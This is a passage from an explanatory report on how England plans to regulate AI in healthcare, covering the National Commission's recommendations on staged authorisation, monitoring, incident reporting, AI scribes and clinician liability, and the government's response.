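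More evidence may come from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England. It has launched an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). HSSIB doesn't assign blame, so doctors who sign some notes unread may be more willing to admit it to HSSIB than to their employers. But interviews alone can't show what share of errors doctors catch.

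### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an NHS consultant, and its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

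It concluded that current rules suit unchanging products that regulators can assess once, whereas AI products change often and perform differently from place to place. Of the people who answered its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current framework is good enough to ensure safety and performance, HTN reports. These respondents chose to take part, so their views may not be typical.

The table shows the main recommendations for keeping up scrutiny, with the weakness each could address and who would have to do the work.

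| Recommendation | Weakness it addresses | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | Tests before sale don't show how a tool performs in use | MHRA, makers and the first hospitals to use the tool |
| Regular performance reports | A tool can get worse without anyone noticing | Makers, using data from hospitals |
| Better incident reporting | Hospitals don't learn of faults found elsewhere | Clinicians, patients and MHRA |
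| Fines | Makers may lose little by breaking the rules | MHRA |
| Readiness toolbox | Hospitals may not know whether they can use a tool safely | Health departments write it and hospitals use it |
| Closer control of self-declared products | Nobody outside the company checks them before sale | MHRA and makers |
| Shared responsibility | Clinicians answer for risks they can't control | Makers, hospitals and regulators |

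Hospitals or their staff have work to do in five of the seven rows. The Health Foundation carried out research for the Commission, and its chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. If it lacks these, the recommendations could give more duties to people who already have too little time to check.

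### Staged authorisation

The MHRA compares staged authorisation to the L-plates that learner drivers in the UK must display. Hospitals would use a new tool under close supervision and tight limits until it proved safe enough for fuller authorisation. HTN says the first users could be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

For example, five hospitals might try software that looks for fractures. Radiologists would read every X-ray before seeing the software's answer, and a second radiologist would settle any disagreements. The MHRA would then use the results to decide whether to let other hospitals use the software with less supervision.

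The amount of evidence needed depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the software finds 90% of fractures, and the MHRA wants to be confident that it finds more than 85%. To have an 80% chance of showing this, the hospitals would need about 280 patients with fractures. If one X-ray in five shows a fracture, that means 1,400 X-rays, which five hospitals could collect quickly. To show the same for a condition that appears in one scan in 200, they would need about 56,000 scans.

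Good results in the first hospitals may not carry over to others, as the revised sepsis model's uneven results in the US suggest. Hospitals that can prove they are ready probably have better data and more staff to investigate problems than most. The MHRA could reduce this risk by adding a stage in which some ordinary hospitals use the tool before it becomes widely available.

Clinicians may also check more carefully while the tool is on trial. During that period they act like a learner driver's instructor, ready to take over, and they may pay less attention once the tool is fully authorised. The MHRA would therefore need to know how many errors the tool makes by itself and how many its users catch, and it should measure how many they catch again after full authorisation.

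The Commission also wants the MHRA to be able to approve some changes to a product in advance. A company might propose to retrain its software every three months, test each version on the same 5,000 scans and release only those that meet an agreed standard. Hospitals would get improvements sooner, and the MHRA wouldn't have to assess every update from scratch. But an update can perform better on average and still do worse on some cases, as happened with the software from the Swedish breast screening trial. The agreed test should therefore count the cases on which an update does worse, as well as measure its average performance.

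### Reports, incidents and fines

The Commission wants makers to report more regularly on how their AI devices perform, and to have a clear way to report that a device is getting worse. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, said AI's performance can change once it is in routine use. His company monitors AI for the NHS, so it stands to gain from more monitoring, but the American sepsis results support his point.

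Makers can't write useful reports without help from hospitals. A company that sells fracture software has the software's result for each X-ray, but it doesn't know which patients actually had a fracture unless hospitals tell it. Hospitals would need to send back diagnoses in a consistent form, and someone would have to check that radiologists hadn't simply accepted the software's results.

The Commission also recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report side effects of medicines and problems with devices to the MHRA. Many clinicians don't know that the scheme already covers AI devices, according to *AI in healthcare*, a summary of the evidence by the law firm Browne Jacobson. Telling them would be cheap and should increase reports. But it wouldn't reveal errors that nobody notices, and the scheme is poorly suited to reporting problems with scribes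 that aren't medical devices.

The public would be able to search for safety information about specific devices, including adverse incidents. The number of incidents could mislead people unless it comes with figures on use. Suppose one device has 40 reports from 10 million uses and another has five from 100,000. The second device has far fewer reports, but its rate is more than 12 times as high.

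Fines would give companies a stronger reason to follow the rules. But they could backfire if companies expected more fines for finding more faults, because the easiest way to find fewer is to look less. The MHRA could avoid this by fining companies that fail to monitor their products or that hide problems, and by being more lenient with those that report problems promptly.

### Low-risk products and scribes

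Many makers of AI devices declare them Class I. The Commission says that understanding of their risks and benefits is limited as a result, and that some may need more oversight than self-registration before hospitals use them. It also recommends updating the definition of a medical device to clarify when software counts as one.

For scribes, that definition may matter more than any other recommendation. HTN describes the performance reports as being for AI-enabled medical devices, and the fines as being for manufacturers that break legal requirements. If summarising scribes stay outside the definition, these measures will mostly not apply to them. If they become Class I devices, their makers will have to monitor them after sale, though the makers may still be able to approve their own products beforehand.

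A full independent assessment of every scribe might be excessive. It would cost less for a national body to run all of them on the same set of recorded consultations and publish the results, so that hospitals could compare products. The body would have to use new recordings from time to time so that suppliers couldn't tune their products to the old ones.

### Helping hospitals share the work

The readiness toolbox would help hospitals judge whether they have the staff and procedures to use a particular product safely. Hospitals would share their methods and in return get access to other hospitals' methods. A small practice could start from another practice's list of risks. But hospitals would be assessing themselves, so one that overestimates its monitoring could also overestimate its readiness.

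The Commission proposes that contracts set out what the maker and the healthcare provider will each do to control risks. HTN quotes the Commission's concern that frontline staff could be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". In a scribe contract, the supplier might agree to warn the hospital about software updates and provide access to unedited drafts, while the hospital agrees to audit a sample of notes and give doctors time to check them. A hospital group with 10,000 clinicians can probably negotiate such terms, but a small practice has little power to do so and would benefit from a standard national contract.

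### Who answers for an error the doctor missed

Critics of the current arrangement call the clinician a "liability sink" because the clinician absorbs the blame when an AI system goes wrong. According to Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims and complaints, the Commission recognised this risk and said that professionals shouldn't have to answer for risks they can't realistically manage. Bone (2026) reports in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* that the Commission also said professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI.

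Suppose a scribe replaces one drug with another in a note, the doctor signs it and the patient is harmed. The patient could claim for clinical negligence. For NHS care, a public scheme would normally pay any compensation, so the doctor wouldn't usually have to. The doctor could still face a complaint or an investigation by the General Medical Council, which can stop doctors from practising.

The patient might instead sue the scribe's maker. UK Human Rights Blog explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for "defective" products, subject to several defences. But it is unclear whether software supplied without hardware counts as a product under the Act. The maker could also argue that it had told doctors to review every draft. Browne Jacobson notes that nobody can sue the AI itself, because it has no legal personality under English law. Across the groups that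 answered the Commission's call for evidence, 77% to 88% of respondents said the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps.

Wider use could also change the legal standard. English courts generally ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the doctor did, and whether that view has a logical basis. If most doctors skim AI drafts, a doctor who missed an error while skimming might more easily defend skimming as normal practice. A court could still decide that the practice was unreasonable, in which case hospitals would have to give doctors more time to read drafts, and scribes would save less time.

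Holding the signing doctor responsible makes some sense, because the doctor knows what happened in the consultation and has a reason to look for mistakes they will have to answer for. This works well enough when a note mentions a drug nobody discussed, but badly if the doctor has no time to read the note or if the fault shows up only when someone compares thousands of notes.

Suppliers can often deal with a fault in less time than doctors would spend checking for it. Suppose an AI scribe keeps confusing two drugs, and doctors spend an extra ten seconds on each of a million notes to catch the error. That takes nearly 2,800 hours. If the supplier could fix the fault with 200 hours of work, it should, but it has less reason to if the NHS does the checking and deals with the consequences of missed errors.

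Medical Protection was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation to update product liability law. It represents doctors, so it would naturally prefer makers to carry more of the cost, but its argument that this would encourage safer design is sound. Better contracts can settle how a hospital and a supplier share a loss, but they don't usually give an injured patient a new claim against the supplier. The Commission separately asked the health department to bring organisations together to make sure patients have access to redress.

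NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on indemnity and liability for AI to accompany the Commission's report. The guidance should help hospitals understand how the existing indemnity schemes work, but it doesn't change who is liable.

### What the government has promised

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets out the first steps.

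| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | Choose the first companies for the next phase of AI Airlock |
| By December 2026 | Publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices |
| By spring 2027 | Publish a timetable and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations |
| From 2027 | Consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them |

Some of the commitments are weaker than "accepted in full" suggests. The government has said only that it will explore staged authorisation, and it has given no start date. The pathway's success will depend on details the government has not yet settled, such as how much evidence a tool needs to move to the next stage and who can send it back to an earlier one.

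AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA works with companies to test how to regulate new AI devices, has three more years of government funding. Its next phase will focus on monitoring devices after hospitals start using them. This could produce better monitoring methods, but hospitals will also need staff to apply them. England has roughly 200 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. If each trust had ten AI tools and spent 131 hours a year testing each one, as in the earlier estimate for American hospitals, the trusts would need about 146 full-time staff in total. The NHS is large enough to afford this, but only if someone sets aside the money.

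None of the dated steps changes the law. Draft guidance can clarify how the MHRA applies existing rules, and a consultation can prepare for new ones. Changing the legal definition of a medical device would require new legislation. New fines and a staged route that lets hospitals use a product before full authorisation probably would too. If the consultation took most of 2027 and legislation another year, the makers of many scribes would have no new duties under device law until at least late 2028, more than three years after NHS England first warned about non-compliant products.
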